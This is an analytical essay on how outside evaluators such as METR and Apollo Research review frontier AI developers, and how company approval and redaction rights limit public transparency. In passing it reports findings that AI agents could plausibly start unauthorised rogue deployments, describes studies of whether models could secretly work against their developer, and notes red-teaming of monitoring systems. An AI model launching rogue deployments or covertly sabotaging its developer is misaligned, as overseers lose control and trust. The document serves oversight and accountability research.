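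In its original review, METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. If METR had published only its agreement, readers would have assumed that Anthropic's reasoning was sound.

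METR has had less freedom with OpenAI. METR (2025) needed the company's approval to publish its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. In June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for leaked secrets may require a lawyer, but it doesn't require a communications team, whose job is to look after the company's image.

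METR says such approvals haven't affected its conclusions. After its evaluation of GPT-5, for example, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a document not intended as formal oversight. Readers can't confirm that the redactions had no effect, but a list like his at least shows them what kind of material is missing, and it places almost no burden on the company.

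### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

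The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. This was an improvement on the approval clauses, but the companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any such notice.

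A company could also leave the exercise at any point before it approved its disclosures, and nobody would say it had taken part. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out. If a company is most likely to leave when the findings look bad, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It says this affected the design of the exercise and its later decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A reader commented below the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. The companies METR examines don't pay it, but according to METR's *How we recommend assessing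 risks of loss of control*, they do provide access and free use of their models.

In a more personal account for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a METR author wrote that METR had to work out the structure of its argument in advance and design each question so that its connection to misaligned AI was obvious. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form other than readable text (all four companies said no), but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process, which might have revealed something nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

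The author's contacts passed the answers up to lawyers and communications staff, and METR got back what the author calls "a Very Official Response". For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material. New considerations came up as soon as they could talk to other researchers, so confidentiality had kept useful criticism out of METR's reasoning until late in the process. The author thinks outside auditing can achieve a lot, but would prefer nearly all research to be opened, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

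A reviewer working inside a company avoids some of these problems, since they can follow up on an unexpected finding without sending a new questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But he had to keep the work secret from his manager while it lasted.

### METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic

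METR's next investigation, from August to October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had deeper access to this one company than in its previous investigation, but the company removed much more from the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's description of its access: scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal forecasts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By thezvi's account, METR could respond only by telling readers how much access it had had, that Anthropic had redacted the report, and which findings depended on the missing material.

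METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Outsiders can check part of the argument, because the public version includes estimates based on Anthropic's index of test scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before.

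Readers can check much less of what METR said about the future. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where METR was unsure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team had some disagreements. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the report fails to make the evidence transparent.

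Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. His explanation is better than the one OpenAI gave for withholding details of GPT-4, because he described how disclosure could cause harm and acknowledged a drawback of secrecy.

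But McCandlish doesn't discuss showing the full report to a government, which could be done without giving rivals a roadmap. thezvi was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for the report, but recommends that Congress subpoena the full version.

The redacted evidence may bear on whether Anthropic has crossed the RSP's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who attributes the investigation to her colleagues, thought after reading their report that it already had. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it stood against the policy. If the company decides that it hasn't crossed the threshold, outsiders will want to know whether it relied on the evidence it redacted.

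### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI first tried embedded evaluation on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Under such terms, readers can't tell a complete summary from one with the worst finding removed. The two groups said they expected greater transparency in future.

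On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's agreement has the clearest disclosure rules. Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

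The rule about interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and readers would at least learn that something was in dispute. But they wouldn't learn what the employee had said, and evidence about why executives made a decision often comes from conversations.

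The other three agreements are narrower. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers understand and debug models during training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

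Most of this concerns how the models behave rather than why OpenAI makes its decisions. The main exception is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions. That information could answer the sort of question OpenAI left open when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and later released GPT-6.2.

Critics compared the terms with Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's promise of nearly employee-level access. thezvi points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and won't check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader one. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases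 OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and can choose which staff the teams speak to.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. He says nobody had a good answer. The company had reportedly accused the three of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They may resent OpenAI, but they had seen such negotiations from the inside. thezvi also worries that the dismissals will make current staff more cautious when talking to assessors.

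OpenAI's announcement answers part of this criticism. The company described the agreements as a first phase and said its rules were meant to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. ITPro reports that OpenAI planned further assessments. OpenAI also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessment, and thezvi thinks they may well satisfy the accord. But OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge or explain why the terms fall short of it.

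OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments should check safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. The November agreements could do the first two fairly well, but they will do less for transparency while OpenAI controls so much of what the assessors see.

In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, WPXI reports. This would make reviewers less dependent on the companies, because a reviewer with a legal right to test models could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next one.

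### A trade secret and an embarrassing fact

Suppose a developer releases a model in May and writes an honest account of why. The model did much better than expected on long software tasks. The company believes the improvement came from a new training method, which the account describes, and that the model has not learned to cheat on the tests. The head of safety asked for four more weeks to make sure, but the executives refused because a rival was about to launch.

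The arrangements described above would treat the training method and the refusal differently. The training method is a real trade secret. Disclosing the refusal would only be embarrassing, since competitors could do little with the information by June, when the rival's model is out. Outsiders would learn more about the decision from the refusal than from anything else in the account.

| Arrangement | The training method | The refused request |
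|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer may redact it and must justify the redaction | The developer may not redact it as a trade secret, but can leave it out of a summary |
| EU code | The AI Office may see it; the public doesn't | The AI Office should see it; the public probably doesn't |
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic | METR confirms that it is a secret | METR can object publicly if Anthropic redacts it |
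| METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic | Anthropic can remove it | Anthropic can remove it, and METR can say if a finding depended on it |
| OpenAI's July 2026 pilot | OpenAI can redact it | OpenAI can redact it if it counts as sensitive, and the reviewers can't say so |
| Apollo's terms with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact it | OpenAI can't redact it just because it is unfavourable, but may refuse to confirm it if it came from an interview |

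All six protect the trade secret from rivals, but some make it easier than others for the company to hide the refusal too. Under SB 53, the company can do so without redacting anything, by publishing a truthful summary of its tests that never mentions the head of safety. The EU code is better at getting the refusal to an official, because the company must describe how it made the decision. Apollo's rule is the best for the public if the refusal appears in a document that Apollo sees, but it is much weaker if Apollo only hears about it from an employee.

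Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They admit that this still puts a developer's reputation at some risk, because a regulator may dislike what it reads, but they think the company benefits from finding its problems early. That may be true, but a general summary would hide the refusal from the public as effectively as it hides the training method. A better rule would let the developer generalise only the parts that a rival or an attacker could use.

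Redaction is harder when one sentence contains both a trade secret and a safety concern. Suppose the head of safety wanted more time before release because a new training method had made the model's chain of thought less reliable, and the account explains how in detail. If the company removes the whole sentence, it can honestly claim to be protecting a trade secret. A reviewer could ask it to write instead that a change in training had made the model harder to monitor, and that the executives had refused a request for four more weeks to study the problem. Rivals would get a hint about the method, but the public would learn what the executives had known when they released the model.
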